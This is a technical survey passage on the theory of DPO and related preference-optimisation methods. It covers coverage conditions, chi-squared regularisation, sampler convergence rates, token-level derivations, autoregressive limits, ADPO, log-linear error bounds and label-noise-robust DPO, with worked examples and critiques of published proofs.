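Global coverage is very hard to satisfy for tabular policies. For each response y, some tabular policy always gives y, so π_ref must give every response a probability of at least 1/C_glo. There are about 10^94 possible responses of twenty tokens, so C_glo must be at least that large.

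Partial coverage is easier to satisfy, but C_ε can still be large. A policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is below 1 can give a 10% probability to a response that has a probability of less than 0.0005% under the reference policy.

Their counterexample also has three responses, but here π_ref gives y₃ a probability of zero, so the optimal policy uses only y₁ and y₂. At β = 0.1, lowering the implicit rewards of both by 0.1 multiplies their probabilities by e⁻¹, or 0.37, and the remaining 63% goes to y₃. The average squared error in the implicit reward is only 0.01, and the DPO loss does not change because the equal shifts cancel. The KL divergence is infinite, so the policy's score on the RLHF objective is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove that such policies exist for both DPO and IPO whenever global coverage fails.

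The infinity requires a reference probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never produces. With a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰, y₃ would add about 29 to the KL divergence, which is finite but still far too much. No dataset of realistic size would contain y₃.

The theorem also leaves open whether training would find such a policy. In a table with one logit per response, gradient descent on this pair raises the logit of y₁, lowers that of y₂ by the same amount and leaves that of y₃ unchanged. From a uniform start, with a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the probability of y₃ falls from 33% to 0.7%, which is a serious mistake if y₃ is the best response. Song and colleagues simulated 500 responses, half of them absent from the data, and found that the average probability of the absent responses rose instead. The loss does not determine the direction of the change, which seems to depend on the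 starting point and the parametrisation.

### Why sampling from the policy helps

Song and colleagues then prove two positive results. Let J be the RLHF objective, with the KL penalty included, and let ε be the average squared error of the reward on responses from π_ref. Under global coverage, DPO satisfies

J(π*) − J(π_DPO) = O( C_glo · √ε ).

For online RLHF, which draws new responses from the policy during training, the constant for partial coverage replaces C_glo. This constant considers only policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β, where R′ is the largest absolute reward that the learned reward model can output. The reference policy has no KL penalty, and its average learned reward is at most 2R′ below that of any other policy. The RLHF policy must do at least as well as the reference policy on reward minus penalty, so its penalty, which is β times its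 KL divergence, cannot exceed 2R′.

With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL divergence is at most 20, and by the closed form from the previous section, no response can become more than e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely. A guarantee with this constant is weak, though far better than one with 10^94.

The separation between RLHF and DPO depends on the bound R′. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail on the same counterexample if the reward model could give y₃ an arbitrarily high reward. They defend the bound by arguing that developers routinely clip or normalise rewards, whereas nothing comparable limits a policy's log ratios. They also show that DPO would have the same guarantee as RLHF if one first discarded every policy with a KL divergence above 2R′/β, so DPO's weakness is that its implicit reward is unbounded on responses outside the data.

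Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) adds the missing KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates it on fresh responses from the current policy, which need no labels. On a summarisation task with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, HyPO cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44.4% to 50.5%. It still did worse than PPO, so the missing penalty probably explains only part of the difference between DPO and online RLHF.

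All these bounds assume an accurate reward. A later section shows that one may be impossible to obtain with a misspecified policy class, even with full coverage.

### A stronger penalty than KL

Online RLHF still needs the data to cover every policy near the reference policy. Theorists of offline reinforcement learning aim to require only that the data cover one good policy, which the learner should then roughly match. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, achieve this with a small change to DPO.

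They measure the coverage of a policy by C^π, the average of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) over the policy's own responses. If π always gives a response that π_ref gives half the time, C^π is 2. The χ² divergence equals (C^π − 1)/2, so it grows with the probability ratio itself, while the KL divergence grows only with the ratio's logarithm. The new method, χ²-Preference Optimization (χPO), penalises the sum of the two divergences. Solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives a different implicit reward:

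β · ( ρ + log ρ ), where ρ = π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x).

DPO has only the term β log ρ. The rest of the loss is the same, except that χPO also clips very large reward gaps. Huang and colleagues keep the KL term because the χ² penalty alone can make some optimal probabilities exactly zero, and the reward formula then fails.

The extra term penalizes large ratios heavily. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimal DPO policy can raise a response's probability by a factor of up to e^(R/β), while the limit for χPO is about 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these limits are about 22,000 and 11.

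The χ² divergence is also the right quantity to penalise. A reward model that is accurate on responses from π_ref may be inaccurate on responses from another policy. Huang and colleagues prove that its error under the other policy is at most about √(1 + D_χ²) times its error under π_ref, so the penalty grows as the learned reward becomes less reliable.

Their main theorem applies to any finite policy class Π that contains the optimum of the new objective and whose implicit reward gaps never exceed some V. It also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and n pairs drawn from π_ref. If β suits the policy π that one wants to match, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average reward of χPO falls short of π's by at most a constant times

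V · e^(2R) · √( C^π · log(|Π|/δ) / n ).

Only the coverage of π appears in the bound. The factor e^(2R) is about 7 for R = 1 but about 22,000 for R = 5. Huang and colleagues attribute this factor to the Bradley–Terry model, in which a large reward gap makes nearly all labels identical. They also have no way to find the best β from the data.

An example with four responses shows the difference. The reference policy gives a safe response, with reward 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare responses, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, with probability 1/(2n). The rest of the time it gives a bad response with reward 0. With n comparisons, there is a fair chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so the learner may guess wrongly which one is good.

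Suppose it does, with n = 100 and β = 0.1. DPO gives the worthless rare response a probability of 60% and the safe one 40%, for an average reward of 0.20. χPO gives the rare response 3% and the safe one 93%, for an average reward of 0.47.

The comparison is less one-sided if DPO can use a different β. At β = 0.22, DPO gives the safe response 83% probability, and its average reward rises to 0.42. Setting β to 1/log n makes DPO's shortfall in this example shrink like 1/√n, the rate that Huang and colleagues prove for χPO. They need a more complicated construction to make DPO fail at every β.

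### Linear and quadratic convergence

So far the question has been which policy minimises the loss. How fast gradient descent reaches it also depends on which pairs it sees. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, prove rates for an idealised version of DPO. Their assumptions are as follows:

- The policy has one free logit for each response in a finite set.
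- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.
- Training starts at the reference policy, with a learning rate of 1/β² divided by the number of responses.
- Each step uses the exact gradient, as if every pair had unlimited labels.

The error for a pair is the difference between its true reward gap and its implicit reward gap. If the sampler draws both responses uniformly, the error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. This convergence is linear, meaning each step multiplies the error by a roughly constant factor. The two proposed samplers converge quadratically, so each error is roughly proportional to the square of the one before. One uses the true rewards and has an error of at most 0.5^(2^T − 1). The other uses the current implicit rewards because the true rewards are unknown, and its error is at most 0.611^(2^T − 1).

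| Steps | Uniform sampler | Sampler using implicit rewards | Sampler using true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.032 | 0.0078 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.00062 | 0.000031 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 0.00000023 | 0.0000000005 |

Linear convergence takes four to five steps to gain each additional correct decimal digit, while quadratic convergence roughly doubles the number of correct digits at each step. The uniform bound takes 29 steps to reach the level that the practical sampler's bound reaches in five.

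The advantage comes from the shape of the sigmoid. The gradient depends on errors in predicted preference probabilities, and a small error in the reward gap z changes the predicted probability by σ′(z) times that error. This slope is 0.25 at z = 0 and 0.197 at z = 1. Under uniform sampling, pairs with large gaps therefore receive a weaker correction, and no single learning rate suits all pairs.

The remedy is to sample each pair in proportion to 1/σ′(z), which equals 2 + e^z + e^(−z). In the sampler that uses true rewards, uniform sampling supplies the constant 2, and the other two terms come from drawing one response with probability proportional to e^r and the other with probability proportional to e^(−r). The correction is then equally strong for every pair, so a suitable learning rate cancels the error to first order and leaves only a squared term. The adjustment to sampling is small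 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, with no pair sampled over 27% more often than another.

Shi, Zhou and Du also prove that uniform sampling cannot do better than linear convergence in general. Their example has three responses with rewards 0, 1/3 and 1, and the result covers every learning rate up to twice the one above.

### What survives with noisy gradients

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a batch of pairs. Shi, Zhou and Du model this by adding random noise of scale s to each component of the rescaled gradient. If s is below 1/576, both of their samplers bring the root-mean-square error down to 14s in about log(1/s) steps. For s = 0.001, the error is at most 0.014 after six steps.

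With noise, convergence is no longer quadratic, and the error is only guaranteed to fall at a linear rate until it is comparable to the noise. The sampler based on implicit rewards also has to discard some pairs whose implicit reward gap exceeds 1. Uniform sampling has no guarantee, because noise can push the policy into regions where the sigmoid is nearly flat. It did worse in the paper's simulations, but there is no proof that it does worse in general.

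For language models, Shi, Zhou and Du approximate their sampler by mixing the logits of the current policy and the reference policy. They ran three rounds of training on Safe-RLHF, a dataset of safety-related prompts, with a reward model as the annotator. The final models beat the reference model on the following shares of test prompts:

| Source of the response pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 73.3% |
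| Current policy | 78.3% |
| Mixed sampler | 80.7% |

The theorem explains at most the last 2.4 points. The theory treats sampling both responses from the reference policy and sampling both from the current policy as the same uniform sampler, applied to different base distributions. Yet switching from one to the other produced most of the gain, which coverage explains better. The win rates are also weak evidence of what people would prefer, because they come from the same reward model that labelled the training pairs.

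### Online DPO and better responses

Drawing new pairs from the current policy turns DPO into an iterative procedure, called online DPO. Kim and colleagues describe a standard version:

1. Train on the existing preference pairs with the DPO loss.
2. Generate new responses with the trained policy, and have people or a reward model label them.
3. Make the trained policy the new reference policy, and repeat.

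If the first round wrongly moves probability to responses outside the data, the second round will sample those responses and the annotators can reject them. But good responses that the current policy almost never produces remain uncovered.

Kim and colleagues also analyse a single gradient step. A response gains probability if its true win rate against the responses it is compared with in the data is higher than the win rate implied by the implicit reward, and loses probability if it is lower. The change is larger when this difference is larger and when the response appears more often. A good response therefore produces a strong training signal only if it appears in the data, and only while its implied win rate is too low. The proof assumes that each response's log ratio can change independently. For a tabular softmax policy, the result holds exactly for the logits, but the probabilities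 also shift because they must sum to 1.

The analysis of response quality uses a much simpler model, in which a response is a single number and its reward falls with the squared distance from a target. The policy is a normal distribution whose mean depends linearly on the prompt. If every round reaches the exact optimum, the error in the policy's weights after t rounds is β/(β + 2tv) times the initial error, where v is the initial variance. With β = v = 1, ten rounds leave about 5% of the error.

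They then replace one response in each pair with the best of K samples. When the policy is far from the target, this increases the curvature of the loss, which helps gradient descent. If the mean is three standard deviations away, the curvature can become about five times as large, but K would have to be in the hundreds for a sample to land near the target. Once the policy is close to the target, a large K instead reduces the curvature by at least a quarter. They give only an upper bound on the size of the gradient, which does not prove that better responses make it larger.

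They tested the idea on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In one run, they replaced the preferred responses in a public dataset with the best of several samples from the reference policy, as scored by a reward model. The resulting policy won 52.7% of comparisons against one trained on the original data. A second round with new samples raised this to 58.6%, though that policy had also trained for longer.

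## Responses generated token by token

The derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single choice, but a language model chooses one token at a time. RLHF combines both views, since its reward model scores complete responses while PPO trains the policy token by token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna et al., 2024) derives DPO with tokens as the choices and arrives at the same loss. In this version, the right probability for each next token depends on every way the response could continue. A table can store these probabilities, but a network has to compute them, which can be very hard.

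### Tokens as actions

The token-level version describes generation as a decision process:

- A state s is the prompt and the tokens written so far.
- An action a is the next token.
- The transition is deterministic. It appends a to s, which gives the new state sa.
- The process stops at a special token that ends the response.

Each token has a reward r(s, a), and the reward of a response is the sum of its tokens' rewards. If people judge only complete responses, the entire reward can be assigned to the last token.

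Two functions describe the optimal policy. The soft Q-function Q(s, a) measures how good it is to write a next, and the soft value V(s) measures how good the current state is:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V(sa)

V(s) = β log Σ_a exp( Q(s, a)/β )

The value of a finished response is zero. The optimal policy is then a softmax of Q:

π*(a | s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s))/β ).

Repeatedly substituting the first two equations into each other until the response ends gives V(s) = β log( average of exp(remaining reward/β) ), where the average is over continuations drawn from the reference policy. When s is only the prompt x, V(x) = β log Z(x).

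### An example with two tokens

Suppose every response has two tokens, the first A or B and the second C or D. The reference policy gives each option a probability of 0.5, and β is 1.

| Response | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A C | 2 | 0.25 | 0.560 |
| A D | −1 | 0.25 | 0.028 |
| B C | 1 | 0.25 | 0.206 |
| B D | 1 | 0.25 | 0.206 |

After A, the average of exp(reward/β) is (e² + e⁻¹)/2, or 3.88. After B it is e, or 2.72. The optimal policy therefore starts with A with probability 3.88/(3.88 + 2.72), or 59%. It favors A even though the average reward is 0.5 after A and 1 after B, because after A it can choose C, which it does 95% of the time.

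The right first token also depends on β. At β = 10, the optimal policy starts with A 49% of the time, because it stays close to the reference policy and would often follow A with D. At β = 0.1, it starts with A more than 99.9% of the time.

### Why the starting value cancels

Combining the formulas for π* and Q gives the log ratio of a single token:

β log( π*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = r(s, a) + V(sa) − V(s).

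When these are added up along a response, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the starting value remains:

r(x, y) = V(x) + Σ_t β log( π*(y_t | x, y_<t) / π_ref(y_t | x, y_<t) ),

where y_<t stands for the tokens before position t. Since V(x) is β log Z(x), it cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as before. The sum of the token log ratios is the log ratio of the whole response, and the result is the ordinary DPO loss.

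In the example, V(x) is 1.19. For the response A C, the first token contributes 0.16 and the second 0.64, and adding 1.19 gives the reward of 2, up to rounding. Although the token A received no reward, its log ratio is positive because writing it raised the value from 1.19 to 1.36. A token's log ratio thus measures how much the token improves the prospects of the response, known in reinforcement learning as the advantage. Moving reward from one token to another without changing any response's total leaves the log ratios the same, so the division of reward among tokens cannot be inferred from comparisons of whole responses.

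Rafailov and colleagues looked for this pattern in a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model they had trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The token log ratios changed mainly at the two errors. This result is encouraging, but it is based on only a handful of examples.

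### Every language model is optimal for some reward

The paper's subtitle calls a language model "secretly a Q-function". More precisely, for any language model, any reference policy with full support and any positive β, there is a token reward for which the model is exactly the optimal policy. To find it, set Q(s, a) to β times the model's logits, compute V from Q, and solve the first equation for the reward:

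r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − β log π_ref(a | s) − V(sa).

Q functions and reward functions correspond one to one. Q can be computed from the reward by working backwards from the ends of the responses, because adding tokens never returns the text to an earlier state. The policy does not determine the logits uniquely, since adding a constant to all of them in one state changes Q and the token rewards but not the policy. These changes cancel in any comparison of complete responses.

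A model trained with DPO is optimal for its own implicit reward, but so is a network with random weights, and the reference policy is optimal for a reward of zero everywhere. Optimality in this sense therefore does not imply that the reward is a good one. Whether the implicit reward resembles the true reward depends on the data and on what the network can represent.

### What looking ahead costs a network

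Splitting a response into tokens does not restrict a tabular policy, because the chain rule of probability can factorise any distribution over responses into next-token probabilities. *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025) proves an exact one-to-one correspondence between next-token models and models that score complete sequences. Converting next-token scores to sequence scores takes time proportional to the length of the sequence, but the reverse requires a sum over all continuations, whose number grows exponentially with their length.

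This sum is intractable, so a network has to learn to approximate it. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes autoregressive models this way, as samplers that replace the sum with a learned network. Blondel and colleagues point out that the next-token scores must then both reflect the immediate reward and summarise the value of every possible continuation.

They also show that if every logit is within ε of its ideal value, the KL divergence from the ideal policy is at most 2Tε for responses of up to T tokens. Keeping this bound to 1 for 500 tokens requires an ε of 0.001. This is stricter than necessary, since the divergence at each token is at most ε²/2, which allows an ε of about 0.06. A large enough transformer can reach any ε, but the theorem that proves this requires an embedding dimension that grows with the vocabulary, and it does not guarantee that a given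 network is large enough.

For some distributions, no network of reasonable size suffices. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) constructs one from bit strings that encode a logical formula followed by true-or-false values that satisfy it. A valid string of length n has weight (1/3)^(n+1), and every other string has weight zero. The weight of a finished string is easy to compute by substituting the values into the formula. But to write the first value, a model must determine whether any solution begins with it. Doing this for every formula would solve satisfiability, which is NP-complete.

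The theorem assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, a standard conjecture in complexity theory. Under that assumption, no autoregressive model can match this distribution if its parameters and computation grow only polynomially with length. More training data or training time would not help. Another theorem gives a distribution whose next-token probabilities are hard even to approximate within a constant factor, although every string has a positive probability. Neither result applies to an exponentially large lookup table, so the problem does not arise for tabular policies.

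The first construction is also an RLHF problem. The weight (1/3)^(n+1) is the probability of a string under a reference policy that chooses 0, 1 or the end of the string with equal probability at each step. Reweighting this policy with a reward of zero for valid strings and minus infinity for all others gives exactly the hard distribution. A finite penalty also preserves the difficulty if it grows in proportion to the length. The true reward can be realisable when the optimal policy is not, because a small reward model could check the finished response, while the optimal policy would have to solve the puzzle before writing its first token.

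The reward can be even simpler if the reference policy is complicated. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) considers a fixed model and one requirement, that the output have a given length. The model generates random values for a formula's variables, then stops if they satisfy the formula and otherwise generates one more token before stopping. The number of solutions can be calculated from the probability of stopping at the shorter length, so computing that probability exactly is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting solutions in general. This rules out an efficient general method for reweighting a given model exactly, but it doesn't rule out training a new network for a particular requirement, as DPO does.

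All these results concern the worst case as sequences grow longer. They do not measure how much foresight ordinary human preferences require, and a preference for polite answers probably requires much less than a logical puzzle does.

A model can also avoid the limit by writing intermediate steps before its answer. Lin and colleagues prove that such models can restrict their answers to the valid solutions of any problem in NP. But the probability of an answer then becomes a sum over all the intermediate texts that could have led to it. DPO needs the probability of each response, so in practice it would have to treat the intermediate steps as part of the response.

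### Autoregressive DPO

The token-level derivation changes the interpretation of DPO but not its loss. Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, change the loss as well. They argue that DPO brings in the token-by-token structure too late, after applying the Bradley–Terry model to whole responses. Their method, ADPO, applies the model at every position and multiplies the resulting probabilities. Let z_i be the implicit reward of the preferred response's i-th token minus that of the rejected response's i-th token. The two losses for a pair are then

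DPO: −log σ( Σ_i z_i )

ADPO: −Σ_i log σ( z_i ).

Suppose a pair has two positions, with z₁ = 3 and z₂ = −1. The DPO loss is 0.13, because z₁ outweighs z₂ in the sum. The ADPO loss is 1.36, nearly all of it from the second position. The two losses have the same gradient at the start of training, but under ADPO the gradient at each position shrinks only as that position's own z grows. ADPO can also divide each response into m segments and sum the log ratios within each. With m = 1, it is ordinary DPO.

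The theoretical case for ADPO is weak. DPO does not need to introduce the token structure earlier, because the chain rule already covers it. After the first token, the two responses in ADPO have different prefixes, so their normalising constants generally differ and do not cancel as they do in DPO. Oi and colleagues remove the constants by choosing a particular reward from each equivalence class. This choice is harmless in DPO, but it changes the predictions of their position-by-position model, so it is in effect an extra assumption about how people judge. The multiplied probabilities also do not add up to 1. For example, with two positions and no difference in reward, each response wins with probability 1/4.

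They also state that ADPO preserves the optimal policy of RLHF. Their proof normalises over complete responses, but their model normalises at each token, and the two agree only if the token rewards already include the value of later tokens. If the last token carries all the reward in the two-token example, normalising at each token gives A a probability of 50% instead of 59%, because the probability of A then doesn't reflect the later reward.

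DPO and ADPO also have different targets. If 73% of people prefer one response in a pair, DPO's loss on that pair alone is lowest when the total implicit reward gap is 1. ADPO's loss is lowest when the gap is 1 in every segment, or 256 in total for 256 segments. In this respect ADPO resembles DPO with a much weaker KL penalty.

ADPO nevertheless performed better than DPO in the experiments. The researchers trained four models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and tested them on GSM8K and on the harder MATH500. With 256 segments, ADPO had the higher accuracy in all eight comparisons:

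| Model | GSM8K, DPO | GSM8K, ADPO | MATH500, DPO | MATH500, ADPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.4% | 68.1% | 18.0% | 21.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.0% | 78.3% | 39.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 87.0% | 88.1% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 67.8% | 70.0% | 32.0% | 33.4% |

The standard deviation over three training runs was below 0.3 points on GSM8K and below 0.8 on MATH500, so the results are unlikely to be due to chance. In a separate test on conversation, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of 45.8% with ADPO, compared with 40.3% with DPO. SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides log-probabilities by length, reached 44.7%, close enough to ADPO's result to be a tie.

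ADPO's improvement over DPO could come from comparing smaller units or from the weaker effective penalty. Lowering β for DPO partly tests this. On GSM8K with Llama-3-8B, reducing β from 1 to 0.5 lowered DPO's accuracy to 62.5%, while ADPO reached 68.6% at the same setting. This counts against the weaker penalty as the explanation, although halving β is a small change compared with a target that can be 256 times larger.

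## Log-linear policies: error bounds and convergence of gradient descent

With a tabular policy, a comparison between two responses has no effect on responses to any other prompt. Log-linear policies share parameters between responses, but they are simple enough that the DPO loss reduces to logistic regression, which statisticians understand well. Theorists can therefore prove how many comparisons DPO needs and how fast gradient descent converges.

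### DPO as logistic regression

A log-linear policy describes every prompt and response by a feature vector ψ(x, y) of d numbers, which training does not change. The parameter vector θ has one weight per feature:

π_θ(y | x) = exp(θ · ψ(x, y)) / Σ_y′ exp(θ · ψ(x, y′)).

If one feature measures politeness, raising its weight makes polite responses more likely on every prompt. A tabular policy is the special case in which each prompt-response pair has its own feature.

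The denominator depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses are compared:

log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_θ(y_l | x) ) = θ · Δ, where Δ = ψ(x, y_w) − ψ(x, y_l).

If the reference policy is also log-linear, with parameters θ₀, the DPO loss on a pair becomes

−log σ( β (θ − θ₀) · Δ ).

This is logistic regression on feature differences. For any other reference policy, its log ratio for the pair enters as a known constant.

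Suppose the two responses in each of ten pairs differ by 1 in a single feature, and the response with the higher value wins seven times. The loss is lowest when β(θ − θ₀) = log(7/3), or about 0.85. Each pair has only one label, but the best implicit reward gap is finite because the pairs share a weight and their labels disagree. If some θ ranks every pair correctly, minimizing the loss makes the gaps grow without bound, as in the tabular case. Such a θ is easy to find when there are more features than pairs.

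The optimal policy is also easy to find when the true reward is linear in the same features, with r*(x, y) = w · ψ(x, y). The closed form for π* gives a log-linear policy with θ* = θ₀ + w/β. Nika and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which the reward can have its own features as long as the policy's features can reproduce them. Because w is divided by β, θ* can be far from θ₀. If w has length 1 and β is 0.1, the distance between them is 10. The theorems below keep θ inside a ball of radius B, which must be large enough to contain θ*.

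### Curvature

The implicit reward gap is linear in θ, so the loss is convex in θ. Its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, shows what goes wrong for other policies. Let u be the implicit reward gap between two responses, g its gradient with respect to θ, and a the label, which is 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and 0 otherwise. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, write the Hessian for any smooth policy as

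average of σ′(u) · g gᵀ + average of (σ(u) − a) · ∇²u.

The g gᵀ term can only curve the loss upwards, while the ∇²u term can curve it either way. In a log-linear policy, g is the constant βΔ and ∇²u is zero, so the second term disappears.

Strong convexity also requires the curvature to stay above some positive number in every direction. This holds if θ is bounded, which keeps σ′(u) away from zero, and if the feature differences in the data span all directions. The second condition is a form of coverage, but a much milder one than for a tabular policy, because the data have to cover only d directions, perhaps a few thousand, instead of 10^94 responses.

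### How many comparisons DPO needs

Nika and colleagues compare DPO with RLHF when both the true reward and the optimal policy are realisable. They measure how far a policy's average reward falls short of the best achievable, ignoring the KL penalty. Up to constants and logarithms, their bounds are:

RLHF: β · KL(π_best ‖ π_ref) + √(d_R / n)

DPO: β · KL(π_best ‖ π_ref) + d_P / (βn)

Here π_best is the policy with the highest average reward, n is the number of comparisons, and d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features. The KL term bounds the reward that either method loses by staying near the reference policy. The other term is the statistical error, and its hidden constant depends on how well the data cover the features.

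DPO's shortfall on the KL-penalised objective shrinks like 1/n because the objective is flat at its peak. For any policy π, the shortfall is exactly β · KL(π ‖ π*), which near π* grows with the square of the error in θ. That squared error is about d_P/(β²n), and multiplying by β gives a shortfall of about d_P/(βn). The proof for RLHF uses the error in the reward rather than its square, so its bound has a square root.

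If d_R and d_P are equal, DPO has the smaller error once n exceeds d/β². With 4,096 features and β = 0.1, that threshold is about 410,000 comparisons. Nika and colleagues conclude that RLHF is better with little data and DPO is better with a lot.

This conclusion does not hold when the reward and the policy use the same features and the reference policy is log-linear. Substituting w = β(θ − θ₀) then turns the reward model's loss into the DPO loss, so both methods return the same policy, provided the limits on parameter size do not affect the solutions. Both bounds apply to that policy, and they differ because of how they were proved. The comparison is more informative when d_R and d_P differ. A simple reward may need only a few features while the policy needs many, and RLHF then has the better bound.

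RLHF's statistical error does not depend on β, so Nika and colleagues suggest that RLHF could set β to zero, although that would remove the protection against reward hacking. But DPO's error grows without bound as β approaches zero. The best compromise for DPO is a β of about √(d_P/n), which gives a total error of the same order.

When the true reward is not linear, RLHF's bound gains a constant, 2ε_app, where ε_app is the largest error of the best linear reward. DPO's bound gains the smaller of that constant and a multiple of β · KL(π_θ* ‖ π*), where π_θ* is the best log-linear approximation to π*. Nika and colleagues argue that lowering β as the dataset grows can make DPO's added term vanish, provided the KL divergence stays bounded.

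Lowering β often does not reduce the error, because π* becomes more extreme as β falls. Suppose two responses have identical features, rewards of 1 and 0, and equal reference probabilities. Every log-linear policy gives each of them 50%. The error, β · KL(π_θ* ‖ π*), cannot be removed with more data, and it rises from 0.12 at β = 1 to 0.43 at β = 0.1, approaching 0.5 as β goes to zero.

### How fast gradient descent converges

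Convexity rules out bad local minima but does not guarantee speed. For that, Nika and colleagues use the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires a constant C > 0 such that, for every θ,

½ ‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ C · (L(θ) − L_min).

The slope must therefore be steep wherever the loss is far above its minimum. Suppose also that the curvature never exceeds M, the smoothness constant. A gradient step with learning rate 1/M then lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2M). By the PL condition, that decrease is at least C/M times the excess loss, so each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − C/M.

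Nika and colleagues apply this to projected gradient descent, which moves θ back to the edge of the ball whenever a step takes it outside. After t steps, the squared error in θ, measured in the directions that the data cover, is at most of order

(1/β) · (1 − β/n)^t.

The error falls exponentially in the number of steps t, but the guaranteed rate is very slow. With 100,000 comparisons and β = 0.1, reducing the bound by a factor of e (about 2.7) takes a million steps, each of which uses the whole dataset.

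The proof also contains a mistake. It derives the PL condition from a positive lower bound on the gradient norm throughout the ball, but the gradient is zero at any minimum inside the ball. The bound fails because the proof adds up the contributions of the pairs as if they could never cancel.

Gradient descent still converges exponentially, because strong convexity implies the PL condition. Let γ be the smallest value of σ′(u) in the ball, and let κ be the condition number of the average of ΔΔᵀ (its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest). Each step then multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − 4γ/κ. This rate does not worsen as the dataset grows. With γ = 0.105 and κ = 100, about 240 steps reduce the excess loss by a factor of e.

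The smoothness constant in the paper is β² · exp(2β(B + J)), where J is the largest absolute log ratio between two compared responses under the reference policy. The exponential makes it extremely sensitive to β:

| Quantity when B + J = 10 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| exp(2β(B + J)) | 7.4 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| Smoothness constant in the paper | 0.074 | 4.9 × 10⁸ |
| A tighter smoothness constant, β² | 0.01 | 1 |
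| Smallest possible σ′(u) | 0.105 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

Taken literally, the paper's constant would lower the safe learning rate from about 14 to two billionths, which is far smaller than necessary. The slope σ′ never exceeds 1/4, and the paper assumes feature vectors of length at most 1, so the curvature cannot exceed β² for any B and J.

The exponential does affect the smallest curvature. Implicit reward gaps in the ball can be as large as 2β(B + J), and at a gap of 20 the sigmoid is almost flat. With a large β, the risk is therefore that training will stall rather than overshoot. Every gap starts at zero, where the sigmoid is steepest, so training reaches the flat regions only if the policy moves far from the reference policy.

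For language models, B + J = 10 is an optimistic assumption. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* reported a standard deviation of 47 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With J = 47, the exponential factor exceeds 10,000 even at β = 0.1.

### Wrong labels

*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) models annotator mistakes by assuming that each label is flipped with a known probability ε below 1/2. If ε is 20%, a true preference of 88% appears as 73% in the labels, so DPO learns a reward gap of about 1 instead of 2, and more data would not correct this.

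Their remedy is a different loss. Write L(y₁, y₂) for the DPO loss when y₁ has the preferred label. The corrected loss is

[ (1 − ε) · L(y_w, y_l) − ε · L(y_l, y_w) ] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the random flips, it equals the DPO loss on the correct label. Swapping the labels changes −log σ(u) to −log σ(u) + u, so the formula simplifies to

−log σ(u) − ε · u / (1 − 2ε).

The extra term is linear in u, so for log-linear policies the corrected loss is convex and has the same Hessian as before. But the loss on a single pair has no lower bound, and the weight on that pair's gradient never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), however well the policy already ranks the pair. Bounding θ avoids this problem in the theorem, but a network trained without such a bound is not protected from it.

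For log-linear policies, the error in θ is at most of order

1 / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n).

Flipping labels with probability ε multiplies the error bound by 1/(1 − 2ε), and the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of that factor. Flipping 10% of the labels therefore requires about 1.6 times as much data, and flipping 40% requires 25 times as much. With ε = 0, the theorem gives an error bound for ordinary DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues describe as the first of its kind. If the reference policy covers the features well, the shortfall in reward shrinks at the same rate as the error bound.

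They tested the corrected loss with GPT-2-large on a film-review task like that of Rafailov and colleagues, using 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 with DPO and 0.99 with the corrected loss, the same as DPO on clean labels. They set the flip rate in the corrected loss to its true value, which developers would normally have to estimate.

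### Why the neural bound does not shrink to zero

The same theorem covers neural policies of the form π_θ(y | x) ∝ exp(f_θ(x, y)). It assumes that f_θ is bounded by α₀, its gradient by α₁ and its second derivatives by α₂. In a log-linear policy f_θ is linear in θ, so α₂ is zero. For any other policy the error bound contains an additional term, which up to a constant is

B · √( α₂ / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) + α₁α₂B ).

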